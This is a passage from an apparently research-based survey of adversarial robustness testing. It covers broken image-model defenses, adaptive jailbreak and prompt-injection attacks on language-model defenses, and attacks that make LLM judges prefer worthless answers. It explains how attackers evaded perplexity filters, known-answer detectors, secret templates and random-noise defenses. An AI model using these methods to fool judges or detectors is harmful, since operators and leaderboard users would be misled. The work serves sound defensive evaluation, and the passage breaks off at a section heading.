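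The designers' own results suggested that their direct attack was too weak. Examples transferred from another model cut the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full access, left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples, so the direct attack should have done at least as well. When a direct attack does worse, its search is probably stuck.

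Athalye's team lists other signs of the same problem. An attack with one large step may beat one with many small steps, or random guessing may find errors that a gradient attack misses. The success rate may also stop rising when the attacker is allowed more distortion. With no limit on distortion, any attack should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.

Other designers overestimated defenses that relied on randomness. One defense resizes each picture and pads its edges at random. Its designers tested it with attacks built for a few fixed resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on the whole range of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye's team averaged the gradient over random draws and cut accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly drops neurons, and its designers tested it only with a single-step gradient attack.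 An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each one, also cut accuracy to 0%.

### The defenses that held

The team could not refute the claims for two of the nine defenses. One was a form of adversarial training in which a strong attack generates new examples against the current model throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The other was a related method whose designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a smaller distortion, close to the 15% found in the retest.

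Even the better of these defenses misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures, and training on one kind of distortion gave only limited protection against others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some other defenses come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, but the same paper says that this size is typically too small for a person to notice.

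### A guide to testing

In a 2019 guide that drew on these failures, Carlini and colleagues advised designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defenses, and to treat a failed attack as a possible mistake in the attack. A defender has to show that no attack works, which no finite set of experiments can prove. Designers who have spent months building a defense are also inclined to believe it works when an attack fails.

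Several simple checks can show whether a defense was tested properly. If doubling the number of search steps raises the attack's success rate, the original search was too short. If an attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure on the defended one is not evidence that the defense works. A model trained to resist one attack needs to be tested against others, because it may have adapted to the peculiarities of that attack.

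The guide also recommends combining attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first five of ten pictures and another fools it on the last five. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each picture, so the classifier's true accuracy is 0%.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to treat a completed checklist as proof that a defense works. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy them all.

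### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

The advice did change what designers tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then retested thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had undergone some adaptive testing. Most of the defenses added no robustness.

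The retests broke the defenses using only known techniques. The original tests had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without tailoring it to the new one. Many had also used an unsuitable loss function, so an attack could optimize the loss perfectly and still not fool the defended classifier.

One detector adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the classifier's scores change, on the theory that adversarial examples are more fragile than natural pictures. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that accounted for the noise and still reported a 71.4% detection rate. But that attack made the classifier abnormally confident, which also made it detectable. Tramèr's team instead created adversarial examples whose scores resembled those of a natural picture from another category. Their final attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector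 flagged none of the adversarial examples, though it flagged some natural pictures.

Another defense makes the classifier's output jump abruptly after tiny changes to the input, which its designers intended to make gradients useless. They assumed that no attack could be stronger than a gradient-based one, and reported 50% accuracy when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr's team averaged across 20,000 small random changes at each step to find the general direction in which to change the input, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

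A third defense was so random that it mislabeled some unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in fifty attempts is about 92%. A judge with random verdicts would have the same weakness if an entrant could resubmit an answer and keep the best grade.

Tramèr's team contacted the designers of every defense before publishing. All but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The team chose each defense to illustrate a different idea, so the sample does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. But they did not select defenses by outcome, and they report every one they initially chose. They claim only that the evidence for the underlying ideas was inadequate, not that the ideas are worthless.

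The team concluded that no program could replace the work of fitting an attack to a defense. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies this conclusion with a tool that builds attacks from components of earlier adaptive attacks and tunes them to each defense. On ten of the 24 defenses tested, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the leading fixed set of attacks, and it did about as well or better on the rest. Much of the routine work can therefore be automated, at least for images, where researchers already had strong attacks to build on.

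### Twelve defenses for language models

Five years later, Nasr and colleagues found that tests of language-model defenses had become weaker than tests of image-model defenses. Designers usually replayed a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget. The team, which includes Carlini and Tramèr, retested twelve defenses against two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, text from a third party, such as an email that an AI agent reads, makes the model act against its user's wishes. An attack on a judge resembles prompt injection because the answer it evaluates is also untrusted text.

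The twelve defenses used special prompts, training on attacks, filters or information hidden from the attacker. Against each one, the team used the methods they thought most likely to work: gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, or human testers. They checked the successful attacks by hand. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

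The three defenses based on training did especially badly. A standard set of attacks succeeded against one of them 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The other two failed in every or nearly every case. All three were trained on attacks produced with existing methods, and Nasr and colleagues compare them to the early forms of adversarial training that failed on images.

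Eight of the defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent uses tools to complete tasks. The table shows results for seven of them with two underlying models. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's own attack text, and "search" is the success rate of the adaptive search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed |
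|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

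Against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, the fixed attack never worked, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A designer who tested a new defense on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score whatever the defense did.

The search was less successful on GPT-5 Mini, where its success rate never reached 90%, and some defenses seem to have helped. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text, lowered the rate from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini but made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per case in a single run, and they believe that several parallel runs would also achieve high rates on GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible because they saw large variation between runs, but they did not test it. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary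 tasks that the agent completed.

The MELON results also show that the search succeeded more often when it used information about how the defense works. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, it succeeded in 76% of cases without that information and in 95% with it.

### DataSentinel

Of the twelve defenses, DataSentinel is the closest to one that an LLM judge might use. It gives a detector model a secret key and instructions to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably overridden its instructions, and DataSentinel rejects the text. The designers trained the detector against an attacker that tried to evade it, and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

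Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get past the detector and also make the protected model do a different task. They tried to switch the model from judging a text's sentiment to deciding whether it was spam, and vice versa. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning bypassed the detector in every case. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense in place.

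The attacker made little progress in the early rounds, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly. A tester with a smaller budget could easily have stopped before that point and concluded that DataSentinel was secure. Its designers had trained it against an adaptive opponent, but this protected it only against attacks similar to those the opponent had found.

### People and programs

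Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of defense and model. At least one participant succeeded against each one, while the search succeeded against 69% of them.

The comparison favors the people because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred participants per case against one run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So a good search program is roughly comparable to one dedicated person, but a crowd finds attacks that either would miss.

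Most individual submissions failed, and fewer than 1% worked against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Reporting only the average success rate would make the defense look strong, even though an attacker can reuse a single successful submission. The average also depends on who entered. With some models, submissions succeeded more often against a defended system than against an undefended one, probably because participants differed in skill and effort.

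### What carries over to judges

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small fixed tests can mislead, that automated attacks are useful but cannot establish robustness, that human testers still find attacks that programs miss, and that automatic graders of attacks are unreliable. They did not test any defenses for LLM judges, so their results give reason for suspicion but are not evidence about any particular judge.

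The warning about fixed tests applies most directly here, because the persuasive texts that failed against GPT-4 were a fixed test. Transferred attacks are only a little more informative. In image research, Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a modest claim of robustness.

Automated attacks are weaker on text than on images. A program can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but in text it has to replace a whole token, and one new token can change a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Automated search may work better against a judge than against an AI agent. An agent either carries out the attacker's instruction or doesn't, so the team had to use a second model to rate how promising each failed attempt was. A judge that returns a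 score or a probability already provides this information. Hiding the score would slow the search, but like the rounding in the spam filter, it would not correct any wrong verdicts.

The null model is evidence for using human testers, because people found the weakness in the template and random search then strengthened the attack.

When a model judges whether an attack has succeeded, the attacking program may learn to fool that model instead of defeating the defense. This happened in one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker raised its score without exposing any weakness in the defense. Anyone testing a judge can avoid the problem by using answers known to be wrong, or a constant answer that ignores the task, because no second judge is needed to establish that a high grade for either is undeserved.

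Attacks on images are tested under a limit on how much each pixel may change, often 8 steps on a scale of 255. Text has no agreed equivalent, and adding the word "not" can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Each study of judges therefore has to set its own rules, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Testers also can't check whether attacks succeed more often as the allowed distortion increases, as they should. A limit on the number of tokens the attacker may add could serve as a rough substitute.

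Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the text can't change the plan, so the attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen cases. These defenses suit only some tasks. They are a poor fit for grading because a judge's verdict has to depend on the answer it reads.

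## Which defenses stop the constant-answer attack, and at what cost?

Zheng and colleagues, who built the null model, tried four defenses against it: keeping the judge's template secret, filtering out improbable text, adding a reminder to the template, and changing characters at random. The table shows how often the null model still won on AlpacaEval. "Structured" is the hand-written text that fakes a comparison, and "search" adds a prefix tuned by random search.

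| Defense | Judge | Attack text | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-3-8B | Structured, with search | 95.4% | 86.3% |
| Secret template | Llama-3-8B | Structured, with search | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| None | GPT-4 | Structured | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Perplexity filter | GPT-4 | Structured | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Reminder | GPT-4 | Structured | 62.5% | 42.6% |
| Random characters, insert 20% | GPT-4 | Structured | 0.0% | 0.0% |
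| Random characters, swap 20% | GPT-4 | Structured | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Random characters, patch 20% | GPT-4 | Structured | 28.9% | 16.8% |

Zheng and colleagues covered only the secret template and the filter in the first version of their paper, and added the reminder and the random changes in the ICLR version. In every test with GPT-4, they reused their existing structured text without adapting it to the defense.

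### A secret template

The null model works by imitating the judge template, so an obvious remedy is to hide the template. But entrants want to know how the judge will grade them, so the team tried a compromise in which the maintainers publish paraphrases of the template and grade with the private original.

ChatGPT wrote four paraphrases of AlpacaEval's official template. The researchers ran their random search on these paraphrases, with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and the resulting answer reached an LC win rate of 92.1% on the official template. Its win rates on the four paraphrases ranged from 90.0% to 94.6%, so the unseen template was no harder to beat than the ones used for tuning. Tuning directly on the official template had given 95.4%, so keeping the template secret lowered the attack's win rate by only about three points.

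The defense did so little because the paraphrases preserved the original layout, which the attack imitates. ChatGPT reworded the sentences, for example changing a request for a "leaderboard" to a request for a "ranking". But all four versions kept the original headings, the order of the slots, the punctuation around each answer and the labels "m" and "M". The layout would therefore have been public even if the maintainers had hidden the wording.

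Hiding the template's layout might work better, at least on GPT-4. Versions of the structured text that copied less of the template won far less often on that judge, so an attacker who had to guess the headings might also do badly, unless the judge's replies revealed them. The researchers did not test a template with a secret layout, or any form of secrecy on GPT-4.

This test was adaptive because the attacker knew about the defense and tuned the text on everything the defense left public. The attacker may also have had part of what the defense kept secret, because the structured text contains a sentence copied from the official template, and the paper does not report whether the team replaced it for this experiment. Any such advantage was probably small, since the tuned prefix accounted for most of the attack's success on Llama-3-8B.

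Keeping the template secret does not change how the judge grades ordinary answers, because the operator still uses the same one. But outsiders can no longer reproduce a score or check the template for bias.

### A perplexity filter

The search-tuned null model contains scraps of code and random words that no honest entrant would write. A perplexity filter is meant to catch this kind of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

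PPL = exp( −(1/n) · [ log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ ] )

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the geometric mean is about 0.35 and the perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing the last token with a random word of probability 0.0001 lowers the geometric mean to 0.05 and raises the perplexity to 20.

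A long answer can hide a short burst of nonsense from a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole text. If 32 nonsense tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 sit among 288 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, the overall perplexity is only about 16. A windowed filter computes perplexity separately for each short stretch of text, so it can still measure the nonsense at 1,000.

Zheng's team used windows of 32 tokens and computed the probabilities with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the reference model's answers, so the filter would never reject one of those. The rule is lenient because one answer out of 805 determines the threshold, and an answer full of code or rare names could raise it far above the perplexity of ordinary prose. The filter could still reject answers from other honest models, since some may have even higher perplexity.

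The structured text stayed below the threshold, and its win rate did not change. It consists mostly of readable instructions, template headings and repeated punctuation, which a language model can predict fairly well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern in a test on emails that an AI assistant retrieves, where a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text.

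It is less clear whether the search-tuned version, which had the headline score of 86.5%, would also pass. The researchers plotted the perplexity of both versions, but they claim only that the structured text passes, and they report no win rate for the tuned version with the filter in place. They also write that the filter fails to identify adversarial outputs "consistently", so it may catch some. Even if it did catch the tuned version, the attacker could go back to the structured text and still score 76.8%.

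The attack was static, since nobody wrote the structured text with a filter in mind. It still refutes the defense at this threshold without an adaptive test, because an informed attacker could submit the same text and do at least as well. The team did not report whether a lower threshold would have caught the structured text or how many honest answers it would have rejected.

Experiments on jailbreaks and spam suggest that a stricter threshold would reject many harmless texts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that the windowed filter it introduced, which Zheng's team copied, flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes an attack that raised the maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples. Ordinary texts varied so much in perplexity that any single threshold would have let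 many attacks through or rejected many harmless texts. The paper recommends such filters only in combination with other defenses.

An attacker can also include the filter in the search. In *Baseline Defenses*, the attacker added a penalty for high perplexity to the loss. The resulting attacks almost always passed a filter that scored the whole text, but only 20% passed the windowed version, and a heavier penalty made the attack itself stop working. This result favors windowing, but it held only against the search methods of 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported a successful jailbreak of a safety-trained model behind a windowed filter, using a random search that discarded every candidate the filter would catch. The null model's prefix also comes from a random search, so an attacker could easily make the same change.

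### A reminder to follow the first instruction

The null model's text contains a second, fake task. In 2023, Xie and colleagues proposed protecting ChatGPT from jailbreaks with "self-reminders", which are added sentences that urge the model to respond responsibly. Zheng's team adapted this idea to the judge by adding the sentence "You should prioritize the first instruction" to its template, in both the system message, where the operator sets general rules, and the user message, which contains the task and the answers.

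The reminder makes sense because the real task always comes before the fake one, whichever order the answers are in. Adding it lowered the null model's raw win rate from 59.5% to 42.6%. The LC win rate fell only to 62.5%, because the length correction again raised the short text's score, this time by 20 points. A null model at 62.5% would still be near the top of the leaderboard, where the best verified model had 57.5%. This comparison is rough because that model was scored without the reminder in the template.

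The 62.5% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the structured text predates the reminder and the researchers neither rewrote it nor ran a new search with the reminder in place. Without any defense, their search had raised the raw win rate by 17 points, and the reminder lowered it by the same amount. An attacker who knew the reminder's wording might therefore regain all 17 points, though this is a guess until someone tries it.

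The team did not measure how the reminder affects ordinary grading. One extra sentence adds almost no computation, but it could distort some verdicts. For example, if a user asks for a poem about the sea and then adds, "Actually, make it about mountains," a judge told to prioritize the first instruction could prefer a poem about the sea. Checking for such errors would require only a second run on ordinary answers with the reminder in place.

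### Random changes to the characters

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed the fourth defense, *SmoothLLM*, against jailbreaks. They had noticed that attack strings found by automated search are fragile. Some kinds of random change to 10% of the characters in such a string cut its success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A majority vote then decides whether the replies count as a jailbreak, and the system returns one of the replies that agree with the majority. There are three ways to change a share q of the characters:

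- Insert: choose q of the characters at random and add a random new character after each one.
- Swap: choose q of the characters at random and replace each one with a random character.
- Patch: choose one continuous block containing q of the characters and replace the whole block with random characters.

Robey and colleagues also worked out when the vote helps. If a random change disables the attack in any one copy with probability α, the chance that it does so in a majority of N copies, where N is odd, is

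P = sum over t from (N+1)/2 to N of C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t)

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, the defense succeeds about 94% of the time if α = 0.8, but only about 32% of the time if α = 0.4, which is worse than using a single copy. The vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so an attacker only needs a text that still works more than half the time after the noise is added.

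Inserting or swapping 20% of the characters reduced the null model's win rate to almost nothing, while the patch variant left a length-controlled win rate of 28.9%. The layout of the attack text may explain the difference. If each character has a 20% chance of changing, a copied heading of ten characters survives intact only about 11% of the time, and the attack text needs several such headings. A patch destroys one block and leaves the other four fifths of the text untouched, so the fake comparison sometimes survives.

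The researchers tested only the fixed structured text, so these zeros do not show that the defense would withstand an attacker who accounts for the noise. Such an attacker could run the random search with the character changes on and average the results over many random draws. A similar method broke a defense that randomly resized images. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resists an adaptive version of the well-known token search, but they measured this on jailbreaks, where the attack is a fragile string added to a request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as only moderately effective against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

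### Damaged answers against clean ones

Zheng and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM's noise on genuine answers. Swapping 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate almost to zero, and they concluded that SmoothLLM is impractical for judges.

This conclusion depends on whether the reference answers were also damaged, which the paper does not report. It mentions only changes to "the normal model response". The original SmoothLLM alters the entire prompt, which for a pairwise judge would include the template and both answers.

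At an error rate of 1.25%, a 2,000-character answer contains 25 random errors. If both answers had errors at this rate, neither would have an advantage, and GPT-4o should have kept roughly its usual win rate. The fall in its win rate to almost zero is easier to explain if the reference answers stayed clean. The judge would then have been right to prefer them over answers full of typing errors. In that case, the experiment shows that GPT-4 notices typing errors, but it is little evidence of how well a judge with SmoothLLM would grade.

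The same doubt applies to the null model's scores of zero. If the team damaged only the entrant's text, even good answers scored near zero with 1.25% of their characters changed, so a worthless answer with 20% changed would have lost whether or not the noise disabled the attack. A fairer experiment would damage both answers equally and count how often the judge's verdicts on ordinary pairs change. The paper also does not report how many copies the team used or how they combined the verdicts, so it is unclear how closely their version followed the original.

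Even a fair experiment would probably find some drawbacks. Robey and colleagues themselves report a small but "non-negligible" loss of ordinary performance, and *Semantic Smoothing* warns that character changes can damage a harmless request so badly that the model no longer understands it. For a judge, the noise may also destroy the details it has to grade. One wrong character can stop a program from running or turn a correct number into a wrong one. If the noise puts errors into both answers, the judge may no longer be able to tell which was right. Each extra copy also adds a call to the judge, so with ten copies, AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons would take 8,050 calls.

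### Two ways to get a misleading result

Random insertion has the best win-rate result in the table, cutting the null model's score to zero. But the attack was static, so a better-informed attacker might score far higher. The table also covers only worthless answers, so it doesn't show how accurately the judge grades ordinary ones under this defense. Zheng's team usefully tested GPT-4o's answers too; without that check, the defense would have looked close to perfect. The reminder had a more modest effect, and the researchers neither adapted the attack to it nor graded ordinary answers with it in place.

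The failures are easier to interpret. The filter did not flag the structured text at a threshold chosen to avoid flagging the reference model's answers, and the paraphrases reduced the attack's success by only three points when the attacker had tuned on them. The reminder and the random changes may have some value against this attack, but measuring it would require testing them against an adapted attack and on a set of ordinary answers.

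## Do detectors, prompt defenses and judge committees hold up in wider tests?

Zheng and colleagues tried four defenses against a single attack text. Other researchers have tested more defenses on more judges, including detectors, extra instructions in the template, committees and a second grading. Few of their attacks took the defense into account, so most of the success rates below are lower bounds on what an informed attacker could achieve. The literature is also small. For their survey of judge security, Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works and selected 45. Their classification has a category for attacks on judges and one for judges that help defend other systems, but none for defenses of the judge itself.

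### JudgeDeceiver

*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2024) introduced JudgeDeceiver, a method that optimizes text so that a judge will prefer the answer containing it.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, compared JudgeDeceiver with other attacks on two small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and added attack text to the end of one answer. Random text of the same length changed the verdict in only 1.2% to 1.5% of cases, so extra length alone had little effect. A plain request to choose the answer worked about 5% of the time. JudgeDeceiver succeeded in 22.8% and 24.1% of cases on the two judges. The team's own attack, which directly raises the probability of the desired verdict, succeeded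 in 31.2% and 32.4%. They tested no defenses and did not swap the order of the answers.

These figures may understate the original JudgeDeceiver attack. Shi's team designed it to use gradients, which requires a model's weights, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also classes it as an attack by someone with access to the model's internals. Maloyan and colleagues instead describe it as a universal text that needs no access to the judge's parameters.

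Shi's team tested JudgeDeceiver against known-answer detection and two kinds of perplexity filter, and found all three insufficient. An attack tuned to a judge is adaptive towards a detector placed in front of that judge only if the attack's search also accounts for the detector. JudgeDeceiver's search penalizes improbable text, so the perplexity tests were at least partly adaptive. The search has no such term for known-answer detection, so that defense failed against an attack that was not optimized to evade it.

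### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection is DataSentinel's test without the special training. The operator's software picks a random key, such as "K7Q2", and tells a detector model to repeat it and ignore the suspect answer that follows. If the model repeats the key, the software passes the answer to the judge. Otherwise, it rejects the answer.

An attacker who knows the method still does not know the key, since the software can pick a new one each time. The method is weak because the detector and the judge read the answer in different settings. The detector's prompt contains no rival answer and no request for a grade, so a text optimized to sway a comparison may not stop the detector model from repeating the key, and the text then passes. An answer that falsely claims an expert has approved it may also pass, because it contains nothing that would keep the model from repeating the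 key.

An informed attacker would look for text that changes the grade without disrupting the repetition of the key. Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel in a similar way, though the model it protected was classifying texts, not grading answers. Shi's test on judges did not adapt the attack to the detector, but it is enough to show that the detector's basic version is weak.

### Eight defenses on one task

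Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their testing framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, eight defenses and 13 models, with eight tasks ranging from translation to mathematics. For each task, a small model wrote deliberately poor answers, and the researchers checked by hand that they were poor. The attacker then modified these answers to win a better grade or, in pairwise tests, to beat a good reference answer.

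Eight of the attacks are fixed texts or simple transformations, and the other seven use a search. Some of the searches ran on a different model from the judge under test, so those attacks were transferred. The attacker did not know the defense in any of the tests, so all the results on defenses come from static or transferred attacks. Li and colleagues leave attackers who know the defense to future work.

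They tested the defenses on translation only. Three are detectors: two perplexity filters and a separate language model that checks each answer for attacks. The other five change what the judge reads:

- Re-tokenization breaks the text into different tokens from the usual ones, which may disrupt a carefully tuned attack.
- Delimiters mark where the answer starts and stops.
- A warning tells the judge to expect manipulation.
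- A sandwich prompt repeats the operator's instructions after the answer.
- An adapted version of StruQ puts instructions and answers in separate, structured fields and removes reserved markers from the answers.

In the table, "ordinary grading kept" for a detector is the share of harmless inputs it accepts. For the other defenses, it is how well the judge's normal scores are preserved. "Combined risk" is the average of the attack success rate and the share of ordinary grading lost. The first row is derived from Li and colleagues' figures for most of the defenses, by adding each defense's reduction in attack success to the success rate that remained.

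| Defense | Attack success | Ordinary grading kept | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (calculated) | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Language-model detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| StruQ, adapted | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9% |
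| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8% |

Delimiters, warnings and sandwich prompts add almost no overhead but did not reduce attack success. StruQ reduced it slightly, from a higher starting rate of 66.3%. The original StruQ method also trains the model to respect the separation between instructions and data. Li and colleagues' version leaves out this training, so their result does not test the full method.

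The defenses that stopped many attacks also made ordinary grading worse. Re-tokenization was the strongest defense, but it preserved less than a third of the judge's normal behavior. The perplexity filters rejected more than half of the harmless inputs because their threshold was stricter than the one the null model passed.

Li and colleagues consider the language-model detector the best compromise because it has the lowest combined risk of the eight. It needs one extra call per answer and rejects a third of harmless inputs. An undefended judge has no such loss in ordinary grading, so its combined risk is 29.9%, slightly lower than the detector's 30.3%. This difference is much smaller than the variation between translation directions, so on this measure the best defense does about as well as no defense. An operator who worries more about cheating than about rejecting honest answers could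 reasonably give cheating more weight and choose the detector.

The language-model detector also reads the attacker's text, so an informed attacker could try to fool it as well as the judge. Li and colleagues did not test this, so the detector's 27.3% is also a lower bound.

### What counts as success in RobustJudge

When the judge grades single answers, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the change in the judge's score is greater than the change in a separate measure of the answer's quality. This avoids counting real improvements as successful attacks, but it also counts cases where the attack text made the answer worse and the score stayed the same. For GPT-5, the average success rate was 82.8%, although the change in score exceeded the change in quality by an average of only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

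Pairwise results are easier to interpret because an attack succeeds only if the judge chooses the poor answer over the reference. The strongest attack, a fixed text that combines several simpler attacks, succeeded in 94.6% of single-answer tests but only 51.1% of pairwise tests. Even the pairwise figure includes any mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

Translation was one of the less vulnerable tasks. Across three attacks and four judges, the average pairwise success rate was 35.3% for translation, compared with 74.0% for summarizing code and 69.6% for summarizing text. The defenses might therefore perform differently on summaries, where a judge weighs vaguer qualities such as relevance and completeness.

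The combined fixed text beat every search-based attack, and the searches that relied on a model's weights or on a word list did especially badly. But Li and colleagues limited the budget of every search and ran some of them on models other than the judge, so these results are weak evidence about searching directly against the judge, which worked very well for the null model.

### Changing the template

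Li and colleagues also found that the choice of judge template can matter more than any of the added prompt defenses. They compared three common templates on translation, using the same three fixed attacks and a pairwise judge. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on average with the Arena-Hard template and 42.8% with one from Google's Vertex service. But the Arena-Hard template was the worst of the three for Mistral-7B, with an average success rate of 61.7%.

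The researchers then tried to build a better template. They divided existing templates into six components, such as the judge's role, the criteria and the request for an explanation. Starting from the Arena-Hard template, they changed one component at a time and kept the version that best resisted a single fixed attack. To save computation, they used one judge, OpenChat-3.5, and one translation direction, Chinese to English.

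The resulting template worked well on some other judges. The average attack success rate fell to 17.5% on Mistral-7B and 3.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, lower than with any of the three original templates. Li and colleagues claim that the new template consistently outperforms existing ones, but their results for OpenChat-3.5, the judge they used for tuning, contradict this. The average attack success rate on that judge was 6.1% with the new template, compared with 2.1% for Arena-Hard's template and 3.1% for Google's.

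These tests are static because the attack texts stayed the same while the template changed. An attacker who knows the new template can write a text to fit it. The new template has the judge write its own answer before comparing the candidates, as Arena-Hard's does, and the null model's text for Arena-Hard had already bypassed that instruction.

### A commercial judge

Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge and PAI-Judge Plus, two grading services that Alibaba Cloud sells. Each scores answers from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including accuracy and relevance, and gives an overall score. Alibaba does not reveal the underlying models, the prompts or any defenses, so the researchers could only submit answers and read the scores.

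The tests all used the same flawed answer. Six existing attacks barely changed its scores, and a new search guided by the service's own scores did not reliably raise them. A combined attack succeeded without correcting any of the answer's errors. On PAI-Judge, different versions of this attack produced average subscores between about 3.0 and 8.0, and the highest overall score was also about 8.0.

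PAI-Judge Plus was more erratic. One version of the combined attack brought the average subscore close to 9.0, but two others brought the overall score down to about 1.0. These failures would not matter to an entrant who can submit many versions and keep the best grade.

The six existing attacks were static or transferred. The combined attack was adaptive only in that it used feedback from the service. The attacker did not know what defenses, if any, the service had. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a case study of one answer can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. They reported their findings to Alibaba's team.

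### A search that evolves attack texts

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, built an attack that uses the judge's replies to improve its text. Their program starts with 50 candidate texts, then combines and alters the most successful ones for up to 20 rounds. This takes at most 1,000 queries and needs no access to the judge's weights.

The search succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable of five judges, and in 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus, the least vulnerable. It sometimes improved little on a simple command to give a high score, which succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on Gemma-3-4B and slightly outperformed the search on Llama-3.2-3B.

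Two choices make these rates hard to compare with others. An attempt counted as a success if the judge's score changed by at least two points, up or down. Maloyan and Namiot also considered attackers who can alter the operator's instructions, which a leaderboard contestant cannot do. The search had an average success rate of 53.2% when the attacker controlled only the answer and 68.5% when the attacker could alter the instructions.

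### What the 42.1% measures

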